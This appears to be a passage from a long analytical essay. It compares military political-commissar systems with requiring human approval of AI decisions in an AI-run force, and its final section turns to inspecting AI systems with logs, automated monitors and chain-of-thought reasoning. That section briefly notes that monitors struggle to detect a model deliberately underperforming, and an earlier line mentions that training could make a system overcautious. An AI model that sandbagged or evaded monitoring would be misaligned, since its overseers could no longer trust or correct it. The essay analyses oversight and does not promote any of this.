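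Soviet leaders evidently thought the morale work was worth keeping. Marshal Zhukov, as defence minister in the mid-1950s, abolished the company political officer because he wanted commanders to lead without constant meddling. The Party dismissed Zhukov in 1957 and restored the post in January 1967, but without the commissar's old power to countersign the commander's orders. The CIA links the post's return partly to a new draft law that lowered the conscription age from 19 to 18, which would bring in younger recruits.

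## Have other armies paid the same price?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) still pairs its commanders with political commissars of equal authority, an arrangement the Red Army gave up in 1942. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* dates the first Chinese commissars to 1929, when the Communists' army was still a guerrilla force. Saddam Hussein's Iraq controlled its army mainly by other means. Russia brought back political officers in 2018, but gave them much less power than their Soviet predecessors had.

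### Two equals and a committee

In a Chinese brigade, the unit's Party committee decides important matters by vote, and both the commander and the commissar are supposed to accept the result. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) describes a standing committee of five or six senior members that leads the unit from day to day. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander his deputy. The commander then carries out the military side of the committee's decisions, and the commissar the political side.

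*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a study by the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), describes how the Chinese army approves a plan. The staff writes it, the Party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. In an American brigade, the staff writes the plan and the commander approves it. The Chinese commander can only recommend promotions, which the political officer and the committee approve.

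A Soviet commissar in 1918 countersigned an order that the commander had already drafted. A Chinese commissar leads the committee that makes the decision, so he can shape a plan much earlier, but he needs the other members' votes. He reports to the commissar one level up instead of to the commander. T2COM writes that he gives no specific input into the commander's evaluation but does report on the commander's loyalty, while Lim writes that he comments on the commander's performance to the commander's superior. Either way, a commander who wants to be promoted has good reason to stay on friendly terms with his commissar, as Soviet commanders in the 1970s had with their *zampolits*.

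### When there is no time for a vote

When there is time, the Chinese army requires the committee's prior approval, but in an emergency the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards. According to T2COM, the political officer may do this too. Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*, a collection of summaries of papers by US officers, adds that the committee remains the main source of decisions even in combat, and that a commander who acts alone must justify himself to it later.

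In principle, this exception removes much of the delay blamed on the Soviet system, but only if commanders dare to use it, and Lim concedes that the definition of an emergency may be too vague. Suppose a commander values acting at once at 3 and would lose 10 if the committee later condemned his decision. He should act alone only if he thinks the chance of condemnation is below 30 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning an army could keep its rule unchanged and still become slower because its commanders had become more afraid of the committee.

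T2COM thinks the need for consensus in PLA committees can delay decisions in fast-moving situations, and notes that the PLA is exploring the use of artificial intelligence to make decisions faster. It recommends that American forces try to slow the committees further and provoke disputes between commanders and political officers. T2COM was looking for weaknesses to exploit, so it may have overstated the delays.

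China's Communist Party, by contrast, regards dual command as its army's "greatest characteristic and advantage" over Western armies, according to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'*. Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, defends it more modestly. He argues that most military decisions are not urgent, that Western commanders also consult their staffs before making them, and that a second opinion can catch one man's mistake. He compares the commander and commissar to a father and mother, who may disagree but probably still raise a child better than one parent would.

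Neither side has much combat evidence, because China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam. Lim's best example is a skirmish with the Vietnamese navy at Johnson South Reef in March 1988, when the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took the captain's place and directed the ship's operations. This shows that one commissar could command a ship, but not how quickly a captain and a commissar reach a decision together.

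The PLA has tried to make its commissars more competent. T2COM writes that political officers generally must lead a platoon or company before taking up political work. Since 2014 the PLA has pushed them to learn more about operations, and naval commissars must pass exams in the subject. By contrast, most Soviet political workers in 1940 had not finished secondary school. A Chinese commissar is therefore less likely than a Soviet one was to misunderstand a sensible plan and block it.

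Some scholars whom Lim cites think that commissars are subordinate to commanders in practice, because officers on the military side outnumber them on the committee. If so, dual command slows the PLA only a little, but it also gives the Party less control than it has under the rules. The committee system does not seem to have been enough for every mission. The Jamestown Foundation's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command* describes a practice of putting senior officers aboard submarines for important voyages, because the navy thought long deployments needed extra political and operational supervision.

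### What the purges show about the overseers

In January 2026 the Chinese defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026) quotes the army's newspaper accusing them of undermining Xi Jinping's personal authority over the armed forces. In September the leadership expelled both men from the Party and the army, alleging disloyalty and corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

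At the end of October, the Party confirmed the expulsion of 33 Central Committee members, 16 of whom came from the military, according to La Opinión's *Xi realiza la mayor purga en la historia de su gobierno* (2026). The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, has shrunk from seven members to two: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the army's head of discipline.

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, compiled a database of senior officers purged since 2022. By February 2026 it listed 36 officers who had been officially purged and 65 who had possibly been purged, judging by their absence from important meetings. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, MIT political scientist Taylor Fravel used the database to estimate the share of leadership posts affected.

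| Group | Total | Purged or possibly purged |
|---|---|---|
| Full generals and admirals in 2022 or promoted since | 47 | 41 (87%) |
| Full generals and admirals Xi promoted from 2020 | 35 | 29 (83%) |
| Senior leadership posts | about 176 | about 52% |

An officer's absence from public view is only a rough sign that he has been purged. Wang Qiang, the Central Theatre commander, went missing and later reappeared, but Xi then replaced him. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that in November observers had to identify the new regional commanders from insignia and seating arrangements at a meeting in Beijing.

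If these men were disloyal, the commissar system screened them very badly. Political officers and Party committees approve promotions in the army they rose through, and Xi had personally promoted 29 of them since 2020. Any screening that works at all should make the top ranks more loyal than the officer corps they were chosen from. So if more than four-fifths of the new generals were disloyal, then nearly the whole officer corps was, or the screening favoured the wrong people, or the generals turned against Xi after he promoted them.

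A simpler explanation is that the purges, like Stalin's in 1937, reflect the ruler's fears more than the number of disloyal officers. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University, writing in the CSIS collection, calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring, because anyone near the top of the PLA has taken bribes, paid them or tolerated them. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or read slow progress towards his military goals as disloyalty. Chong Ja Ian, a researcher at Carnegie China quoted by La Opinión, expects the campaign to depend more on how secure Xi feels than on how much corruption there is.

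Chinese commissars have been no more immune from purges than Soviet ones were. In every branch of the armed forces, at least one commander and one political commissar have been removed or are under investigation. Miao Hua, who directed the army's political work, was expelled too. Fravel finds that 53 per cent of the purged officers at the level of theatre commands came from the command track, so close to half were presumably political officers. Each theatre has one commander and one commissar, so this is about the split we would expect if both jobs carried the same risk.

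The one general left on the commission comes from the discipline inspectors, who investigate officers through a separate channel. The Soviet government similarly relied on the Special Sections to check on both commanders and commissars. But two leaders of the discipline commission have been purged or gone missing, so a third set of overseers has not solved the problem either.

The purges have probably made the PLA less able to run large operations. In 2024 it began major exercises around Taiwan within four days of an action by Taiwan's government. In 2025 it took 19 days to respond in April and 12 in December. The April drill looked hastily organised, and the command responsible for Taiwan did not announce the drill's name until the second day. That command had just lost its commander, and a better-planned exercise followed a week after Xi appointed a new one in December. Exercises with Russia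 fell from 14 to six. But Bonny Lin, who directed the analysis, accepts that political reasons could explain the delays around Taiwan. China's smaller military activities in the region also increased over the year.

Empty posts rather than committee votes caused these delays, since the committees were also there in 2024. Fear may do more lasting damage. Christensen worries that new generals will pass only good news to Xi, and The Indian Express' *In the name of discipline, Xi has centralised power further* similarly says that errors are rarely reported upward when everyone is protecting himself. Its author, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in India, also thinks frightened commanders will act assertively to prove their loyalty. Most accounts of the Red Army describe timid commanders, though ordering hopeless attacks to please Moscow was also common enough there. Joel Wuthnow of the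 US National Defense University is more optimistic about the PLA. He expects the replacements to be better educated and more experienced in operations than their predecessors, and thinks Xi may trust them more.

### Saddam Hussein loosens his grip

Iraq is a better case for judging what close control does in battle, because it fought Iran for eight years and its ruler changed how he controlled the army during the war. Political scientists call such methods, which protect a ruler against his own army, coup-proofing. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, asks why an army that should have fought badly throughout the war fought rather well towards the end.

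*The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, extends the argument to North and South Vietnam and to Iran. It compares how armies handle promotion, training, command and information. A ruler who mainly fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, restricts realistic training, keeps decisions in the capital and discourages units from sharing information with each other. A ruler preparing for a conventional war promotes on merit, trains troops hard, lets commanders decide and encourages units to share information. Talmadge judges armies by how well their units hold together, handle basic tactics and carry out complex operations, so an army can lose a war and still score well.

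Of the four areas, a commissar's second signature directly affects only command. North Vietnam's army had political officers throughout, yet it generally fought well, which Talmadge attributes to a regime that had little fear of a coup and could concentrate on the war. South Vietnam had no comparable commissars, but its presidents considered the risk of a coup when they moved and promoted generals, and many of its divisions fought badly. Whether an army has commissars is therefore a poor guide to how heavily its government interferes with it.

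Early in the war with Iran, Saddam promoted loyalists, limited training and made commanders refer decisions to Baghdad. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip, and that summer it retook the border town of Mehran. Talmadge argues that Saddam changed his methods because he came to see losing the war as a greater threat to his rule than a coup. He gave more weight to competence in promotions, expanded training and let his generals plan. In April 1988 Iraqi troops retook Faw in less than two days, and they won several more offensives that summer.

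The improvement suggests that loosening control helps, since the same country was fighting the same enemy, but several other things changed at once, as they had before the Red Army's success against the Finns in February 1940. Iraq also used chemical weapons on a large scale and received American intelligence, and by 1988 Iran was exhausted. The training and freedom to plan probably mattered a good deal, because chemical weapons alone had not won Iraq the earlier battles. It is harder to say whether they mattered more than Iran's exhaustion.

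Saddam loosened control over some units more than others. The improvements were greatest in the Republican Guard, which began in 1963 as an armoured brigade protecting the regime in Baghdad. Eisenstadt (1991), in *Iraq's Republican Guard*, writes that Saddam expanded it during the war both to attack Iran and to balance the growing regular army. He could let the Guard's commanders use their own judgement partly because he trusted them more, and a stronger Guard protected him against everyone else. The Soviet government did something similar in October 1942, when it stopped requiring commissars to sign orders but kept the Special Sections.

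### Comparing many armies

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, look for the same pattern across countries. They argue that coup-proofing makes soldiers worse leaders, discourages initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. They find that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it performs on the battlefield.

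Comparing opponents makes sense because two heavily coup-proofed armies might be equally clumsy, and neither would suffer for it. Wollenberg made much the same point about the Civil War, in which the Reds only had to match an enemy with the same Russian habits. But there were only about two dozen wars between states in those years, and several were between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The result could therefore partly reflect whatever made Israel's army good, or other things that made its neighbours' armies bad, such as poor schooling. Like the cross-national data on blocking detachments, it also doesn't show whether coup-proofing makes armies perform badly or whether insecure governments have both weak armies and a lot of coup-proofing.

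*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon 2016) argues that leaders who weaken their armies to prevent coups compensate with alliances, unconventional weapons and other substitutes. Iraq's chemical weapons fit this description. If the paper is right, battle results understate the damage to these armies, because they include the help of allies and weapons that a better army might not have needed.

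None of these comparisons measures the effect of commissars. Coup-proofing includes rival armed forces, promotion for loyalty and limits on communication between units, so a country could score high without having any political officers. Pilster and Böhmelt's result supports the general claim that guarding against an army weakens it, but it doesn't show how much of the damage would come from requiring a commissar's signature on orders.

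### Russia's new political officers

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia dismantled its system of political officers. President Putin began rebuilding it in 2018 with a new military-political directorate. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* reports that the new political officers, unlike some of their Soviet predecessors, cannot overrule commanders. Their official duties are to motivate soldiers, maintain discipline, give lectures and keep soldiers in touch with their families, which makes them closer to the *zampolits* of the 1970s than to the commissars of 1941.

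Russia's political officers have become much more numerous during the war in Ukraine. Viktor Goremykin, the deputy defence minister in charge of them, told the army's newspaper for Political Officers' Day in May that their number had more than tripled in recent years, mainly through new posts in units. He gave no totals, and the army itself has grown, with about 300,000 reservists called up in the autumn of 2022 alone. Goremykin also said that political officers frequently take command in critical situations. He has an interest in saying so, but it has probably happened many times, because the war has killed and wounded so many officers.

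Eurasia Daily Monitor interprets the expansion as a sign that Putin doubts his army's loyalty, and warns that officers resent the interference. Both claims are plausible, but the only first-hand evidence for the expansion is Goremykin's interview. An army full of tired reservists also needs people to look after morale, whether or not its government fears a coup. The most serious armed challenge to Putin during the war, the mutiny of June 2023, came from the Wagner mercenary company, not from the regular regiments the political officers were meant to watch.

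There is little evidence on whether political officers have made Russian troops fight better or worse. Russian columns stalled outside Kyiv in the first weeks of the invasion under commanders who did not need a political officer's approval. Evidently an army can have rigid plans and poor coordination even when no commissar has to sign its orders. The Red Army had both problems in 1926, when commissars were losing the power to countersign orders.

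### Cheap and costly supervision

The threat a ruler sees strongly influences how tightly he controls his army, but not always in the same direction. Saddam and Stalin both faced a dangerous foreign enemy, but Saddam loosened control after losing Faw, whereas Stalin brought commissars back after losing Minsk. The difference may lie in how they explained their defeats. A ruler who blames incompetence has reason to give good officers more freedom, while one who blames cowardice or treason will want more overseers. By October 1942 Stalin seems to have moved towards blaming incompetence, at least when commanders failed.

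A long war can make it safer to loosen these controls. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states, because war closes off many of the ways officers plot. A ruler who keeps his controls in place through a long war may therefore be accepting worse performance in battle for protection he needs less than he did in peacetime. He may not realize this until he has lost several battles.

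Requiring overseers to approve combat decisions probably affects speed more than anything else. Suppose a commander and his commissar take 20 minutes to agree. A division with 12 hours to prepare its next move loses less than 3 per cent of that time, but a company that must react within five minutes responds too late. This supports Lim's suggestion that an army wanting political officers should put them at brigade level and above, where politics also has more bearing on decisions. He would rank them one step below the commander. The PLA has political officers down to company level, so its exception for emergencies matters most in its smallest units.

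Training makes an overseer less likely to interfere foolishly, but an officer who understands tactics well enough to judge a commander's plan could usually be leading troops himself. The Red Army was short of tens of thousands of officers in 1941, and by the following year it needed its best commissars as commanders. China can more easily keep trained officers in political posts because it is not losing them in battle.

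## What would human approval of decisions cost an AI-run force?

In an AI-run force, AI systems would direct the units while people set the aims and supervised. At the end of 2026 this was still a projection. If a government built such a force and required a person to approve each decision before it took effect, that person would be in much the same position as a commissar countersigning a commander's order. Like the commissar system, the requirement could cause delay, divide responsibility, and give approval to an overseer who understands less than the one he oversees.

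### What armed forces have handed over so far

AI systems already do much of the work that leads up to an attack. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told journalists in October that armies use AI to analyse intelligence, identify targets, operate drones and run cyber-attacks. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports his warning that the role of human judgement is shrinking rapidly.

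A few weapons have gone further and selected their own targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that people sent to a location near Bakhmut in 2024. The drones selected their targets there and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first deaths of this kind. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then seems to have chosen the exact target, probably the propane tanks.

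American plans go beyond current practice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The doctrine foresees AI systems that start actions while people monitor them, whereas at present a person starts them. It also says that fast-moving wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true, because the doctrine's passage is about the future.

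On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command is still a concept, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The US Army has orders to create autonomous units in its aviation, armour and artillery, among other branches. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that planners were still settling the command's outline. A four-star officer would lead it, so even under this plan people would command the machines.

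### What the American rule requires

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the wording on human judgment did not change from the earlier version and has been central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving that wording ambiguous.

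The directive does require approval for each new type of autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The Pentagon evidently accepts that nobody can approve every shot at a salvo of incoming missiles.

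A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for more input. Outsiders have little way of checking how this works in practice because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The directive's biggest gap for an AI-run force is that it covers only weapons and exempts cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. An AI system that planned an offensive, ranked the targets and told human crews where to fire could fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

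The directive may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) was still citing the 2023 version. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which doesn't imply approval in advance. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force.

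### Twenty reviewers or four

A regiment in 1941 had one commissar and one commander, who wrote orders at human speed. An AI system could produce decisions much faster than people can read them, so a rule requiring human approval has to specify how many reviewers are needed and how long each may take.

The following numbers are illustrative. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision clears 30 an hour. A force that makes 600 decisions an hour then needs 20 reviewers on duty at any moment, and 60 to cover three eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds a decision, a reviewer clears 180 an hour and four reviewers on duty are enough. But 20 seconds is barely enough time to read a summary, so the check may become a formality.

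Twenty reviewers can handle 600 decisions an hour only if the decisions arrive evenly, and in battle they don't. If 200 arrive in the same minute, the reviewers need 20 minutes to clear them. The queue would be longest when the fighting was fiercest, and commanders would want the reviewers to hurry.

It might also be difficult to find people to approve the decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. The office that helps teach its guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

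In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. One intelligence officer told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and did dozens of these checks a day. The magazine's sources put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

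If the officer's account is right, the officers had time for longer checks. Checking sixty targets takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each and two hours at two minutes each, which still fits into a shift. The checks were probably short because superiors wanted targets quickly and the officers had come to trust the system, and hiring more reviewers would not have changed either cause.

Whether a check is worth its delay depends on how fast the opportunity disappears. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 attacks, of which five are mistakes. A good attack is worth 1 and a mistake costs 20. A two-minute check catches 60 per cent of the mistakes and a 20-second check catches 10 per cent. The reviewer never rejects a good attack, but good attacks lose value while they wait. If c is the share of mistakes caught, t the length of the check and h the time in which a target loses half its value, then

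gain from checking = 5 × c × 20 − 95 × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

| | Target loses half its value in 30 minutes | Target loses half its value in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute check | +56 | −11 |
| 20-second check | +9 | −10 |

A proper check is worth far more than a quick one for the slow target, but both do more harm than good for the fast one. This changes if a mistake would be much worse, for example because the strike might hit a neutral country. If a mistake counts as a loss of 500, the two-minute check gains more than 1,400 even for the fast target. The decision is hardest when both waiting and making a mistake would do great harm, as in an apparent missile attack by a nuclear power.

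### Who answers for a bad decision

The Soviet government could punish both the commander and the commissar who had signed a bad order, and it often did. A court cannot punish an AI system, so the blame falls on the person who reviewed its decision, the commander who deployed it, or the company that built it. The reviewer is the easiest to find because his name is on the approval.

Human approval can leave the person who gives it responsible for decisions he had little part in. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that AI can shape the decisions leading up to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final call. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that this person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Military Times reports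 no figures from her on how often this happens, but her description matches what the Israeli officer told +972.

An AI system would remove part of the commissar problem. A commander could put off a hard decision until his commissar agreed to share the blame, but software has no career to protect and would not delay for that reason, though its training could make it overcautious. The system's engineers and the person reviewing its decisions can still rely on each other too much. Engineers may accept more errors because a reviewer will catch them, while the reviewer approves quickly because engineers have tested the system. Suppose engineers would accept errors in 5 per cent of proposals if nobody checked them, but accept 8 per cent because somebody will. If the reviewer catches 30 per cent of those errors, 5.6 per cent of proposals still go through wrong, which is worse than having no reviewer.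 He has to catch more than 37.5 per cent to reduce the number of errors.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on which choices their superiors make them justify. In a memo on counter-drone equipment signed on 28 September, the Pentagon told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo is about getting equipment to the troops and does not change the rules on using it. The requirement makes sense as a way to speed up a slow bureaucracy. If it applied to attacks, however, refusing would take more work than agreeing, and a tired reviewer with a queue would agree more often.

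If reviewers faced prison for approving a mistaken strike but no penalty for rejecting a sound one, they would reject anything doubtful, and the force would become as hesitant as the Red Army is said to have been. A government that wants honest reviews therefore has to judge reviewers on both kinds of error, by examining rejected proposals as well as strikes that went wrong.

### Overseers who understand less than the machine

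Commissars often had to judge orders they did not fully understand, but they could look at the commander's map and talk to the scouts themselves. A person who reviews an AI system's proposals may see only what the system displays. If the system has mistaken an ambulance for a truck, the reviewer will see it labeled as a truck.

Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the September hearing that statistical AI systems fail differently from ordinary software. A small change in the input can produce a very different output, and it may be hard to work out afterwards why the system made a recommendation. A reviewer who has learned when human officers tend to go wrong may therefore look for the wrong signs.

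People also tend to follow a machine that is usually right. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students missed it about 40 per cent of the time, while students with no aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. A reviewer in a war may not have correct information to check against, as these students did.

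In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Chapa wants the armed forces to teach more of their people about AI, with special training for those who work on targeting. But if the pattern holds for officers, a short course might make a reviewer more likely to rely too much on AI than no course would.

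Neither experiment used officers, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Professional training and fear of killing the wrong people might make officers more careful. But officers also work under time pressure and answer to superiors, which could make them less willing to contradict a system those superiors have chosen. The experiments show that people rely too heavily on machines even in calm conditions, but the results are a poor guide to how often officers in a headquarters would do so.

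People may review an AI system's proposals less carefully as the system improves. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each meets a mistake about every 20 minutes and stays alert. If one in a hundred is wrong, he meets one about every three hours and 20 minutes. By then he has approved 99 correct proposals in a row and has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. An army could keep its reviewers alert by adding false proposals to the queue, much as airport security staff are shown test images of weapons, but each false proposal would delay a real one.

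An army could choose its human reviewers for their competence, which could give them an advantage over most Soviet commissars. But, as with trained commissars, this would keep good officers from other work.

### When the enemy cuts the link

A commissar lived with his regiment, so the Germans could not easily separate him from his commander. But the person approving a drone's attack may be many miles away, and his approval has to travel by radio. In Ukraine both sides heavily jam each other's radio links. Losing a signal matters a great deal there because drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

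Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let software take over from human operators. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army that had needed five to ten drones for each hit would need fewer than two. The figures are rough, and drone makers have a commercial interest in high ones, but even a much smaller improvement would be hard for an army to refuse.

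This kind of autonomy doesn't necessarily remove human approval. An operator can choose a vehicle on his screen and approve the attack before jamming cuts the link, and the software then flies the drone the last few hundred metres. He only loses the ability to call off the attack, for example if a bus pulls up alongside. Armies have also kept the link, most simply by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

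The difficulty is greater for a drone that has to find its own target after losing contact. If it must turn back without approval, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming it. The US Army's analysts recommend a similar tactic against China's Party committees. If the drone may continue without approval, it will be choosing targets unsupervised in the conditions where its sensors are most likely to be confused. A government that wants human control in a jammed area has to decide in advance what the drone may do alone.

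### What approval can prevent

The first argument for requiring human approval is that a person would notice some mistakes that a machine would not. A machine trained to recognise tanks may fire at a tank whose crew are climbing out with their hands up. Fifty copies of one program may also all mistake the same kind of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher in the same hour, whereas 50 tired officers would make different errors. Somebody who has to approve the attacks might notice the repeated error after about ten of them. This works only if one reviewer sees enough of the attacks, so dividing the queue among 20 people could hide the pattern.

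A person may also prevent an escalation. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that this was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve more than five. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have fired back if he had reported an attack. But Petrov had a few minutes to apply knowledge of war that the warning system lacked. He would have been much less useful with 20 seconds and a screen that showed only the system's conclusion.

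Geiss, the UN official, has similarly warned that opaque AI systems increase the risk of error, miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. If two AI-run forces faced each other, each might respond to the other's moves within seconds, and a crisis could grow before either government knew about it. A pause for approval would give both governments time to talk, but each would fear that the other had not paused.

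Human approval has not prevented terrible mistakes in forces that people run. This spring the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It's not clear whether AI played any part. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September, worried that the rush to adopt AI may have led to faulty operations. Approval also doesn't prevent harm when the approver wants the outcome. Russian operators had already sent their drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, so asking them to confirm the propane tanks as the target would probably not have saved anyone.

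The US government argues that weapons with autonomous functions, properly used, can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them. The argument appears in an American paper for the UN arms conference in Geneva in November, quoted by Actualno, a Bulgarian news site relaying a Newsweek report. The claim is plausible for guidance, since a drone that hits what its operator chose does less damage than one that loses its signal and falls on a house. It is much less clearly true when the weapon chooses the target. The United States also has an interest in making the claim, because it opposes a binding treaty on these weapons.

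### Approving limits instead of acts

A government could require human approval for only some decisions. It could approve the aims of an operation and leave the rest to the AI system, or approve limits within which the system may act. It could also require approval only for a few kinds of action.

Approving limits takes the reviewers far less time than approving every act. If one approved mission covers 50 of the earlier force's 600 decisions an hour, the reviewers have 12 missions an hour to approve. Six people could do this, with half an hour for each mission, whereas approving every act took 20 people and gave each decision two minutes. Nobody has to answer during the fighting, so jamming matters less, and the reviewers can ask for better intelligence before they sign. But if they set a limit badly, all 50 decisions are wrong.

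The Bakhmut swarm had the crudest kind of approved limit, a selected area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," its maker said of that area. That might be acceptable in a field that holds only enemy soldiers, as long as none of them is wounded or surrendering, but in a village it would be a massacre. A limit would therefore need to specify where and when the machine may attack, against what kinds of target and with how much risk to civilians, and the machine would have to be able to recognise these things. CNAS (2021) proposed seven principles for using autonomous functions in combat while preserving human judgement and reducing the chance of losing control.

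Some acts are too serious to approve in bulk by setting limits, such as strikes near a border, attacks in towns and anything to do with nuclear forces. If 30 of the 600 decisions are of this kind and each gets ten minutes, the reviewers need another five people. The force would then have 11 reviewers on duty instead of 20, and each would have time to think. China's Party committees do roughly the opposite and waive the vote in emergencies.

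Some people would go further than requiring human approval and ban some weapons outright. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called before the Geneva conference for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on systems whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Banned weapons would not need human reviewers, but a government that kept to the ban would have to rely on its enemies doing the same or be willing to fight at a disadvantage when they didn't.

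Someone has to decide which class each decision belongs to, and at 600 decisions an hour, that would have to be the AI system. If the system wrongly classified a strike on a border town as routine, no reviewer would see the strike. A simple rule that doesn't depend on the system's judgement, such as sending every strike within ten kilometres of a border to a person, would be harder to get wrong, but it would delay many harmless decisions.

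## Could inspecting AI systems replace approving their decisions?

In October 1942 the Soviet government stopped requiring a second signature on commanders' orders, but it kept people in the army who could report on the commanders. A government with an AI-run force could similarly let its AI systems act without waiting for a person's approval, while inspectors watched them at work or checked the results afterwards.

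Most of the evidence on whether inspection could replace approval comes from civilian companies, above all OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. During 2026 OpenAI paused some of its systems and published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. Its figures mostly describe its own products, and none comes from a battlefield.

### What an inspector can see

An army could test an AI system in prepared situations before using it, and then log every command and message the system sent. People cannot read such logs as fast as AI systems produce them, so developers use automated monitors. These are other AI models that read the log as it grows and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

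The log can also include the system's reasoning. Many current models write out a "chain of thought" in more or less ordinary language before they answer or act. This text is useful because actions don't always reveal intentions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that can't see the reasoning can still recognise many highly destructive acts, but it cannot easily tell whether a model that does badly is failing on purpose. The NKVD had the same difficulty judging why commanders had been defeated.

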